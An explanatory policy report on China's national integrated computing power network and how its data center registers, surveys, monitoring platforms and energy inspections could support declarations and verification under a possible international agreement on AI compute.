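# China's national computing power network as a basis for declaring and monitoring AI compute

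## What is China's national computing power network, and who runs it?

China's national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网) is a state-led program to link data centers across the country with fast data lines, so that a computing job from one region can run in another. Planners in Beijing have picked eight regions as hubs and steer new data centers toward them. They are also building platforms that show how much computing capacity each region has and how much of it is in use. Officials often compare the network to a power grid. People's Daily qualifies this comparison in *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), explaining that the network carries data and tasks to machines that stay where they are, while a grid carries the electricity itself.

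No single body runs the network. State telecom carriers, private companies and local governments build the data centers. Five government agencies share the planning, and two of them, the National Data Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), each have a platform for monitoring capacity.

The network matters outside China because governments may one day agree to limit or monitor the computing used for advanced AI. Under such an agreement, each state would make a declaration, a formal statement to its treaty partners of what it holds and does. The partners would then carry out inspections, which are visits and other checks that the declaration is true and complete. A government that already counts its data centers would find it easier to declare them, though records kept for planning may not satisfy inspectors.

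### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation done with it. Developers train a model by passing large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less calculation per request but continues for as long as the model is in use. Both jobs use AI chips, which are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. Operators install them in data centers, which supply power, cooling and network connections. Chinese officials call this kind of capacity intelligent computing (智能算力) and count it separately from general-purpose computing and supercomputing.

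The basic unit of computing power is FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and one EFLOPS is 10^18. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), a study of China's data center strategy, describes the 16-bit format (FP16) as less accurate but faster than the 32-bit format (FP32), and well suited to AI. The same chip therefore has a much higher rating at FP16, the precision Chinese agencies now use for intelligent computing.

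Analysts often convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents to compare countries. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second) is the capacity of about 1,011 H100s. The actual number of chips in a cluster can differ from its H100-equivalents, because slower chips are needed in larger numbers to reach the same capacity. Some Chinese clusters run entirely on domestic chips. One in Zhengzhou has 100,000 of them, according to 人民日报's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026).

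China also measures data centers in standard racks, each representing 2.5 kilowatts of equipment. MIIT counted 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, or about 27 gigawatts, according to *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) from the news site 环球网. A rack can hold any type of server, so the count helps estimate power and floor space but is a poor measure of AI capacity.

### From the 2020 plans to the 15th Five-Year Plan

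The network grew out of East Data West Computing (东数西算), a project to process data from China's crowded east in its less populated west. Hanso traces the project to a March 2020 plan at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and to a pilot that September in Lanzhou, in the northwestern province of Gansu. The 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 called for a nationally integrated system of big data centers but did not name the project. Two months later the NDRC announced the computing hubs, as Ouyang and Yang reported in *Computing hubs to boost digital strides* (2021). The implementation plan set nine tasks, one of which was to tighten the monitoring of data centers' energy use, according to a summary by 劉 (2021) for Mizuho, a Japanese bank. The design therefore included some monitoring before the AI boom, for reasons unrelated to AI.

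Construction officially began on February 17, 2022. The NDRC, MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Energy Administration jointly approved the scheme, according to CGTN's *China plans to build 8 national computing hubs with 10 data center clusters* (2022). Hanso groups it with earlier national projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

In December 2023 the same four agencies and the new National Data Administration issued implementation opinions, usually cited as document 1779. Policy until then had mainly concerned where to put data centers, but the agencies now wanted to connect them and operate them together. They called for a national system of scheduling platforms that would link regional, provincial and city ones. They also wanted the hubs to host more than 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according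 to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023).

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, raised the network's standing again. It calls for stronger nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, as quoted in Xinhua's *织就算力一张网* (2026). In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, listed the network among six that the state will build up together, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Premier Li Qiang took up the subject at a State Council meeting on September 11, where ministers again called for better monitoring and scheduling, according to Xinhua's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施，积极推进关键技术和装备研发应用*.

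### Eight hubs and ten clusters

A hub is a region, sometimes a whole province or several. A cluster is a smaller area within a hub where the data centers are supposed to go. At the launch, planners gave the hubs different kinds of work (China Daily, 2022). The clusters below follow the official map that Hanso reproduces.

| Hub | Clusters | Work planned at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Jobs that can wait: background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup |
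| Ningxia | Zhongwei | As above |
| Gansu | Qingyang | As above |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | As above |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Jobs that need a fast network, such as telemedicine and industrial systems |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | As above |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | As above |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | As above |

China wanted more data centers in the west because demand was concentrated in the east, where land and electricity were running short. At the end of 2021, nearly 80 percent of the country's 4.15 million data center racks were in the eastern provinces, close to customers, according to Sixth Tone's *Five Things to Know About China’s Mega East-West Data Center Plan* (2022). The west had available land and electricity, along with wind, sunshine and cool air. In Inner Mongolia, renewable electricity costs about 0.35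 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

However, a signal takes tens of milliseconds to cross the country and back. A National Data Administration official explained in 人民日报's *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024) that self-driving cars and securities trading therefore need computers nearby, while video rendering, backup, and the training and running of AI models can go west. Official policy thus draws large training jobs toward a known set of places, which would make those jobs easier to locate.

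At first the government mostly used incentives. Sixth Tone noted that companies could build outside the hubs but would lose local incentives if they did. The government has since increased the pressure. Under a July 2024 government plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the hub clusters get priority for new large data centers, and cities whose existing ones are more than half empty should generally not plan more. Qingyang is the extreme case of the buildout that followed. It had no large server halls when it was approved as a hub site in 2021. People's Daily reported that by the end of 2025 the city's capacity had passed 110,000 PFLOPS, or about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

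By the end of March 2026, the eight hubs held over 80 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity. That capacity is less concentrated than it sounds, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where much of the industry already was, and the figure covers the hubs as a whole rather than just the ten clusters inside them.

### Building, registering, monitoring and scheduling

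Chinese officials and newspapers use "the network" for several activities that need not go together. One of these, East Data West Computing, is a building program that governs where data centers and the lines between them go. Officials would learn little from it alone about the chips inside the data centers.

A register lists facilities with details such as their owners, locations and sizes. Its quality depends on who has to file an entry and whether anyone updates it. MIIT is assembling a similar catalog for public compute, which is capacity offered to outside customers. Under its interconnection plan (*算力互联互通行动计划*), national, regional and industry platforms are to collect standard identifiers for this capacity. MIIT wants the leading companies' public compute linked by 2026 and nearly all public compute in the country linked by 2028. The plan does not cover clusters that companies keep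 for their own models.

A monitoring system collects data from the machines while they run. Staff at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen that hosts the National Data Administration's test platform, can see how much intelligent computing capacity each region has. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work with the network's partners, told People's Daily that schedulers need live data on the distribution, workload and utilization of computing resources to use them well. The platform can show only the sites connected to it, which made up about 72 percent of national capacity in spring 2026.

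Scheduling means sending a particular job to a particular set of machines. In an example from Xinhua's July 2026 account, a technology company's urgent training job reaches a data center near Chengdu through a regional scheduling platform, and the staff find machines for it. The data center has put about 10,000 PFLOPS on the platform, including capacity that might otherwise sit idle. By August 2026, more than 20 scheduling organizations had joined the National Data Administration's test platform, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). There is still no settled national dispatcher, and central officials can probably see much more capacity than they can direct. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that practice would have to show whether the country needs a unified scheduling authority and how participants should share the proceeds.

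The register and the monitoring system matter most for a compute agreement. The register's list of facilities resembles a declaration, and the monitoring system's data from the machines could help to check it. Scheduling records might also provide information about individual jobs, but only those that pass through a scheduling platform.

### Two agencies with two platforms

The National Data Administration opened in October 2023 under the NDRC. It coordinates data infrastructure and much of East Data West Computing, and it plans to turn the test platform in Shenzhen into a full national one. It says the network's purpose is economic, which means matching supply with demand, cutting costs for small firms, and balancing the eastern, central and western regions. In April 2026, the administration's head, Liu Liehong, spoke of making computing power broadly accessible and available on demand (CGTN,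 2026).

MIIT, which regulates the telecom and electronics industries, runs the China Computing Power Platform with its research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026), published in a telecom industry newspaper in September 2026, sets out the ministry's case for the platform, which was that computing resources were scattered, monitoring lagged behind events, regions coordinated poorly, and nobody had a clear count of what existed. The platform is meant to supply that count, along with data for making policy and regulating the industry. It also contains a marketplace where more than 200 providers offer over 2,000 computing products to more than 10,000 registered companies.

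That admission about the count came from the system's promoters and described a problem of "recent years". Ten provincial-level platforms had joined MIIT's system by August 2025. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide, but later that month China Daily described the connection of the 31 provincial platforms as still in progress. The announcement may mean that the system now reaches every province in some form, though it does not establish that every data center in each province reports to the system.

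The two platforms overlap a good deal, since both monitor capacity and aim to match users with machines. MIIT focuses more on regulation and industry statistics, while the National Data Administration focuses more on moving computing work between regions. A foreign government that wanted a Chinese declaration of compute would have to find out which agency's records it was based on and whether the two agencies' records agreed.

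### How much compute China reports

The national figures have risen fast. In the table, the last column applies the conversion of 989 trillion operations per second per H100.

| Date | Intelligent computing capacity, EFLOPS (FP16) | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| March 2026 | about 1,880 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 |
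| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.91 |

The September figure is the newest and is 146 percent higher than a year earlier. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) adds that 52 facilities now have more than 10,000 AI chips each. These few sites therefore hold at least half a million chips in total, and each is large enough to interest an inspector.

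MIIT set the 2030 target in its five-year plan for the information and communications industry, published in September 2026 and covered in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Meeting it would require growth of only about 37 percent a year from the September level, a quarter of the latest annual rate. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, which co-organized the conference where Xinhua gathered its figures, expects inference to make up 85 percent of intelligent computing by 2030.

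Older statistics are not directly comparable with this series. The official figure for intelligent computing was 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to 环球网's *互联互通推动算力随需获取*, and 788 EFLOPS six months later. Construction could not have increased capacity almost ninefold in that time. The likely explanation is a change in the numerical precision used to measure capacity, since Hanso states the government's earlier target, 300 EFLOPS of total computing capacity by 2025, at FP32. If so, most of the apparent growth between the two series comes from the change of units and would disappear if they were converted to the same precision.

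## What would a compute agreement require a state to declare?

A state that joined an agreement on AI compute would first have to tell its partners what compute it has. The detail required depends on the agreement. If governments promise only to share information, a list of sites and their capacity may be enough. If they promise to keep training runs below a certain size, they also have to account for what their chips are used for.

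No compute agreement exists, and the United States and China do not appear to be negotiating one. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these accounts mentions declaring chips or data centers.

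The detailed proposals come from researchers, and most focus on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI work, and that stored data and algorithms take up very little space. Chips, by contrast, are specialized physical objects, and leading AI projects need thousands of them.

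### Three kinds of agreement

The least demanding kind of agreement would require governments to tell each other where their large data centers are, who owns them and how much capacity they hold, without promising to limit any of it. Governments would have less reason to lie than under a limit, although they might still want to hide military sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. It suggests that governments begin with transparency measures and work up to the full treaty in stages.

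A compute agreement could limit how many AI chips a country owns, or how many it keeps together without monitoring. Partners would need to know the chip models as well as the numbers, because some chips are much faster than others. Declaring serial numbers would stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. Partners would also need to know how the chips are linked, since machines in separate buildings can work as one cluster if the connection is fast enough. Declaring plans for new capacity would give partners some warning before a country reached its limit.

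A limit on training runs or uses would leave states free to own chips but restrict what they do with them. It might cap the computation used to train one model, or require safety tests before a company releases a model widely. Governments would have to declare workloads, meaning which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Some rules would also require them to declare the training code, the data and the finished model.

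The table shows roughly the least that each kind of agreement would need.

| Data | Information exchange | Limit on chips or clusters | Limit on training or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and owners | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip models and counts | Capacity per site may be enough | Yes | Yes |
| Serial numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Links between chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planned capacity | Optional | Yes | Optional |
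| Transfers and scrapped chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Workloads | No | No | Yes |

A limit on how chips are used requires most of the same data as a limit on how many chips a state holds, because a record of use has little value if the total number of chips is unknown.

Workloads are also the most sensitive item. A competitor gains little from a list of data centers, though an enemy could use one to choose targets. A workload declaration can contain a model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) and the code behind it, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets. Baker and colleagues therefore want partners to check workloads on equipment that both sides have secured and that releases only a little information, such as whether a job complied with the rules.

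### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a state declares three data centers with 10,000 chips each, and inspectors count the chips at all three. If they find 14,000 at one of them, the declaration is incorrect. If every count matches but the state has a fourth data center in a disused factory, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

Completeness is usually harder to check than correctness. Inspectors can test correctness by working through the list, or a random sample of it, but they have to find omitted sites by other means, such as satellite images, chip sales records or informants. A declaration copied from the data administration's test platform in spring 2026 could have been right in every entry and still have left out more than a quarter of China's compute, because not every site was connected.

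Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a foreign government would need to confirm, which they call subgoals:

- Declared uses are true (subgoal 1.A). If a company says it trained a certain model on certain data, it really did.
- Declared uses follow the rules (subgoal 1.B). A company might honestly declare a model that never went through a required test.
- Known data centers are fully accounted for (subgoal 2.A). No large job runs on declared chips without appearing in the declaration.
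- No hidden data centers exist (subgoal 2.B). This also rules out secret clusters inside known sites and large numbers of chips spread across many small sites.

If all four claims hold, the state cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. Any violation would have to run on undeclared chips, or on declared chips as either a declared or an undeclared job.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of exposing a false workload report but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the state would build the hidden data center. Better workload reports would not raise its risk of detection. China's monitoring platforms could help account for known data centers but would do little to expose a hidden one, because its operators would not connect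 it.

A state could also split a violation, running some of it on hidden chips and the rest as undeclared work in known data centers. Each part might be too small to attract attention. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall limit, for example at half.

### What the proposals would count

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. That is about 16 PFLOPS, a tiny fraction of what the hub city of Qingyang reports. Machines in different buildings would still count as one cluster if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they were networked to work on the same job.

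Each state would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and interconnections of the chips, along with serial numbers where available. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction.

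The draft also limits the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (not FLOPS, which means operations per second). A developer would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with its code, data and estimated size, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect would have to stay below 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict by the standards of 2025, by which time training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

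The chip threshold is low enough that an unregistered cluster would be too slow for most illegal training runs. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit calculations at half their full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

However, these limits would require very precise workload records in a large data center. At 16-bit precision and half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available every 90 days. The illegal run would use 2.6 percent of them, so a declaration that left 3 percent unexplained could conceal it.

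Baker and colleagues focus on much larger activities, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. On the same assumptions, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, or 19 times the draft treaty's limit. Such a run would use half the capacity of the 10,000-chip data center and be much harder to hide in its records. Baker and colleagues add that governments might reasonably set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

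A lower threshold covers more sites, but inspectors then have to find smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For the smaller sites, foreign governments would rely heavily on the host state, which can make owners report their chips, check sales records and send in the police. A government with good records could do this quickly. It could also use its control of the search to protect a secret project, so the draft agreement also provides for intelligence gathering and inspections of suspect sites.

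Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, leave the training limit to negotiators but warn against exempting medium-sized sites. Several data centers with around 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, they argue, and a state breaking the rules would have good reason to spread its work out. They would therefore track chips from the factory onward, since few companies make them, and rely less on searching for data centers. To support this tracking, a register of facilities would have to connect with records of chip production, imports and sales, including those of China's own chipmakers.

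*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University, reaches a similar view. It assumes that developers will learn to train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring has to extend to small data centers. These proposals share several authors (Aaron Scher, for example, worked on three of them), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

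### Which checks need new devices?

Inspectors could start checking sites and chips with existing equipment. They could visit data centers, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work. Scher, Thiergart and the draft treaty's team are all based at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new hardware either, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

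Checking a chip's location from a distance is less intrusive but less mature. The chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies this method as novel. The method's main weakness is that a capable attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to fake the location. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can withstand such an attack by a state.

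Workloads are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Inspectors would probably need devices that record network traffic or power use, and a jointly controlled data center where they could test operators' declarations.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the security features in existing chips could help. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data without seeing each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues think governments could use this feature to make an important share of AI compute verifiable quickly. Baker and colleagues expect attackers to defeat it, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections. Their caution seems justified for an agreement between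 the United States and China, where each side would have to guard against the other's intelligence services.

Work on separate monitoring devices has begun on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a testbed of H100 servers at the startup Lucid Computing. Both are far smaller than China's largest AI data centers.

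Better devices inside known data centers would not help governments find hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to log the traffic between a data center and the outside world, but explicitly excludes undeclared compute. To find hidden sites, governments would still depend on chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers.

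### A checklist for China's records

To support an agreement, China's records would have to meet these requirements:

1. They cover every site above the agreed size, including those that companies, government agencies and the armed forces keep for their own use.
2. They give each site's location, its owner and the organization that operates it.
3. They give the models and numbers of chips at each site, so that partners can convert them to a common unit without relying on a total in EFLOPS. An information exchange might accept capacity per site instead.
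4. For a limit on chips or their use, they include serial numbers that inspectors can match to the chips in the racks.
5. For the same limits, they show which machines and buildings have links fast enough to work as one cluster.
6. Officials update them on a fixed schedule. Under a limit on chips, the updates include transfers, scrapped chips and planned capacity.
7. For a limit on training or uses, workload records explain nearly all the chip-hours available at each site.
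8. Foreign partners can check them for errors and omissions using evidence that the Chinese government does not control.

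## How are Chinese data centers registered and counted?

Several Chinese authorities keep records on data centers, each for its own purpose. Planners record a project before construction starts, MIIT adds the finished site to a national register, and energy inspectors may later visit to check its electricity use. The information a treaty declaration would need is therefore spread across these agencies.

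Suppose a company wants to build an AI data center with 2,000 standard racks in Shanghai. The racks could supply 5 megawatts to equipment, enough for about 3,800 H100s if each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts. The table lists the site's official records, roughly in order.

| Step | Authority | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Project approval or filing | Local development and reform commission | Company, location, size, investment |
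| Energy review | Local or provincial authorities | Expected electricity use and efficiency |
| Telecom license | MIIT or the provincial communications administration | The company and the services it sells |
| Registration | MIIT, through the city's industry regulator | Each center's size and other indicators |
| National survey | NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration, through local offices | Chip numbers, racks, rack use, investment |
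| Automated monitoring | MIIT, through provincial platforms | Computing resources, reported automatically |
| Energy inspection | The city's industry regulator and its inspectors | Address, operator, server types, floor plan, monthly electricity use |

The first three steps are ordinary permits for a building and a business. For most private projects, companies only have to file their plans, and officials review the expected energy use of the larger ones. The filing and the energy review alert officials to a new site before it opens, but the company can still change which chips it will use. The telecom license is for companies that sell data center or cloud services. A company does not need a license to build a data center only for its own models, so a list of license holders would leave out some AI clusters.

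### The 100-rack threshold

The best public evidence on registration comes from Shanghai, where the city's industry regulator publishes its instructions to companies. In January 2025 it gave them a week to enter each computing center with more than 100 standard racks separately in the registration system of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) platform, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). The regulator was carrying out a national order from MIIT, so other provinces presumably did the same.

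A year earlier, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2024) had surveyed data centers above the same size threshold, using separate forms for those in use, those under construction, those planned, and edge data centers located close to users. Companies sent in those forms by email and post, whereas with the online system they enter their data directly into a national database.

A center with 100 standard racks has 250 kilowatts of equipment. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that can power roughly 200 H100s, or about 24 eight-chip servers, which could fit in one room. A standard rack is a unit of power, so packing the servers into a few dense cabinets would not bring the site below the threshold.

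The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s and their servers need about 21 kilowatts, or eight standard racks, so China's threshold of 100 racks is about 12 times as high. An unregistered site just below China's threshold could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about two months, while 16 H100s would need two years.

The Chinese threshold may be low enough for an agreement aimed only at very large projects, the kind Baker and colleagues have in mind. To keep 5,000 H100s off the register, a company would have to divide them among about 26 sites, each just below the threshold. It would then need fast links between the sites, or a training method that works without them.

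### The 2025 national survey

Three months after the registration deadline, Shanghai's telecom carriers, data center companies and cloud providers had to respond to a national survey of computing capacity. The NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration had ordered the survey, which covered capacity as it stood at midnight at the end of March 31, 2025. The city's regulator passed on the order in *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025).

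The survey covered general-purpose and intelligent computing facilities, including those still under construction or only planned. Companies had to report:

- the number of chips and the share made in China
- computing capacity, standard racks and the share of rack space in use
- investment, construction and operation
- designed energy efficiency and the share of green electricity

This survey is probably the closest known Chinese equivalent of a compute declaration because it includes a chip count. Officials could also use the domestic share to work out how many foreign chips each company holds, which is sensitive given American export controls. However, the regulator's list of topics does not include chip models or serial numbers.

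The common reference date also helps prevent counting errors. If companies reported their chips as of different dates, officials could double-count or miss chips that moved between sites. A treaty declaration would need a reference date for the same reason.

The reporting company bears "first responsibility" (第一责任) for its answers and normally cannot change them after submission. The regulator promised to trace errors and hold companies to account, but it did not specify a fine. It also forbade companies to leak or sell the survey data to anyone and warned that it would deal severely with violators. An operator therefore presumably could not show its answers to foreign inspectors without official permission, though Beijing could declare the data itself.

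Companies had until April 22, five days after the date on the notice, to deliver stamped paper copies and a USB drive. The results would soon have been out of date. China had 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had 14.45 million, a third more, according to 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper under MIIT. A register that companies update once a year would leave out much of that growth for months. The draft treaty's 90-day updates would record it sooner.

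### "One ledger" for the country

In January 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) ordered automated monitoring of computing capacity across the country. It aimed to create "one ledger" (一本账) of China's computing resources, according to 中国电子报 (2026). After an earlier pilot, provinces and companies were to join MIIT's platform in two batches. By the end of 2026, the system was supposed to collect data automatically from all 31 provincial-level regions and from "key computing companies" (重点算力企业). MIIT also wanted a way to check the quality of the data.

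Neither 中国电子报 nor the state broadcaster CCTV, in a summary on 环球网, names the companies that count as key or mentions penalties for those that fail to connect. The telecom carriers and the largest cloud companies seem likely to be included, since they were among the companies that received the 2025 survey in Shanghai. It is unclear whether an AI developer that uses all its chips itself would be. This is an important gap for a compute agreement, because such a developer could run very large training jobs without selling any computing power.

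MIIT announced national monitoring in September, more than three months before this deadline. He Baohong, the chief engineer of CAICT, told Xinhua that the national platform was now connected to the platforms of all 31 provinces and that officials could now establish how much compute the country has. The national platform had gathered several billion monitoring records. But Xinhua's account does not mention the key companies, so that part of the January target may be unfinished.

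### Must companies report?

Shanghai's registration and survey notices are instructions from a regulator. Neither offers companies a way to opt out, but neither sets a fine for failing to answer. Most large operators probably comply because a regulator has other ways to pressure companies that need its cooperation, but that pressure is weaker than a legal duty with a known penalty.

The National Data Administration's separate survey of data resources has a firmer legal basis than the compute survey. Under the Statistics Law, as quoted in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), companies and government bodies must answer such surveys truthfully, completely and on time. The law also bars officials from passing on data that could identify a respondent or using it for anything other than statistics. The Shanghai notice for the compute survey does not invoke this law. Invoking it would have strengthened the duty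 to answer, but could also have made the answers harder to use in a declaration that names individual sites.

Some reporting is voluntary. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited suppliers of computing power to apply to join the city's platforms (*关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*). Suppliers that apply must promise to connect their systems and report the type and amount of compute they offer. In return, the platforms help them find customers, so a company that needs all its chips for its own work has little reason to apply.

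Energy inspections have the clearest legal force. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025) cites the national Energy Conservation Law, among other rules, as the basis for Shanghai's inspections. For 2026, MIIT told local authorities to publish the names of companies that break the rules and to revisit the previous year's offenders. It also told them to inspect every company in several industries, including computing facilities, during 2026 and 2027, as 中国电子报 reported in May.

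### What energy inspectors collect

China inspects data centers to save electricity, but the inspectors collect much of what a partner government would want to know. MIIT's inspection handbook, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), covers large data centers and smaller ones that officials manage as major energy users. For the smaller ones, it suggests a threshold of 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity use a year. That averages about 1.1 megawatts, which would power fewer than 900 H100s and their servers, even without counting cooling.

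A company must file a separate report for each of its data centers. The report includes:

- the address, operator, opening date and floor plan
- whether the operator leases out racks, sells computing power or uses the site itself
- the number of servers and other devices, and how many are built around general-purpose processors (CPUs) or graphics processors (GPUs, the type most used for AI)
- the main kind of work, with AI training and AI inference as separate categories
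- the substations that supply the site and the capacity of its transformers
- electricity use for each month, both for the whole site and for the computing equipment alone

Because the form includes sites that companies run for their own use, these inspections can reach clusters that MIIT's catalog of public compute leaves out. However, the AI training category is self-reported and gives no information about individual training runs.

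Inspectors first check that the report is complete and consistent. They then visit the site, compare the figures with meter records and receipts, copy or photograph the evidence, and question staff if necessary. Company managers and inspectors sign the findings. The provincial authority sends MIIT a table with an entry for each inspected data center. These inspections are more thorough than the checks on survey answers, but they concern electricity. The handbook has no instruction to count chips or record their serial numbers.

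Local authorities publish some of this information. In August 2026 the Shanghai regulator listed 94 computing facilities that each have more than 800 standard racks, and named their operators (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026). Eight hundred racks can hold about 1,500 H100s. China Telecom operates 16 of the 94 facilities, and others belong to projects of Alibaba, Tencent and the AI company SenseTime. The regulator named another 17 facilities for a wider energy inspection. It forbade companies to conceal or falsify data and planned to choose sites to visit after reviewing their reports.

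A foreign government could compare a Chinese declaration with such a list. If the declaration left out a listed building, partners could ask about that building specifically. The comparison would not reveal a site that officials had kept off both the declaration and the list, and the Shanghai list does not give the number of chips in each building.

Electricity records might help find a missing site if partners could see local figures. China's computing facilities used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the country's electricity, according to 中国电子报 (2026). A secret cluster of 5,000 H100s would use about 57 million kilowatt-hours a year before cooling, which is one three-thousandth of the national total for computing and too little to notice. At the local substation, however, it would appear as a constant demand of at least 6.5 megawatts that couldn't be attributed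 to any registered data center. Its operators could try to disguise it by placing the chips in a factory that already used a lot of power.

### Identification codes

MIIT's interconnection plan requires each public compute resource to have a unique identifier, a code that gives the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. Buyers can use the codes to find suitable machines, and regulators can use them to track what is on the market.

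*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the construction plan for the regional and industry platforms, describes the registration procedure. A supplier registers with a platform's service center, receives a code, and files the code with the national platform. The resource then enters the regional catalog. The provincial communications administration builds the code management system and uses it for regulation, while companies build the parts that match buyers with sellers. The regional platforms send information about resources, scheduling and applications to the national platform.

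These codes identify resources such as a pool of machines, so they cannot serve as chip serial numbers. An operator could probably replace some of the chips in a pool without getting a new code. MIIT also wants codes for virtual machines and software interfaces, so several codes could refer to services running on the same chips. Adding up the codes would therefore not give a reliable count of the hardware.

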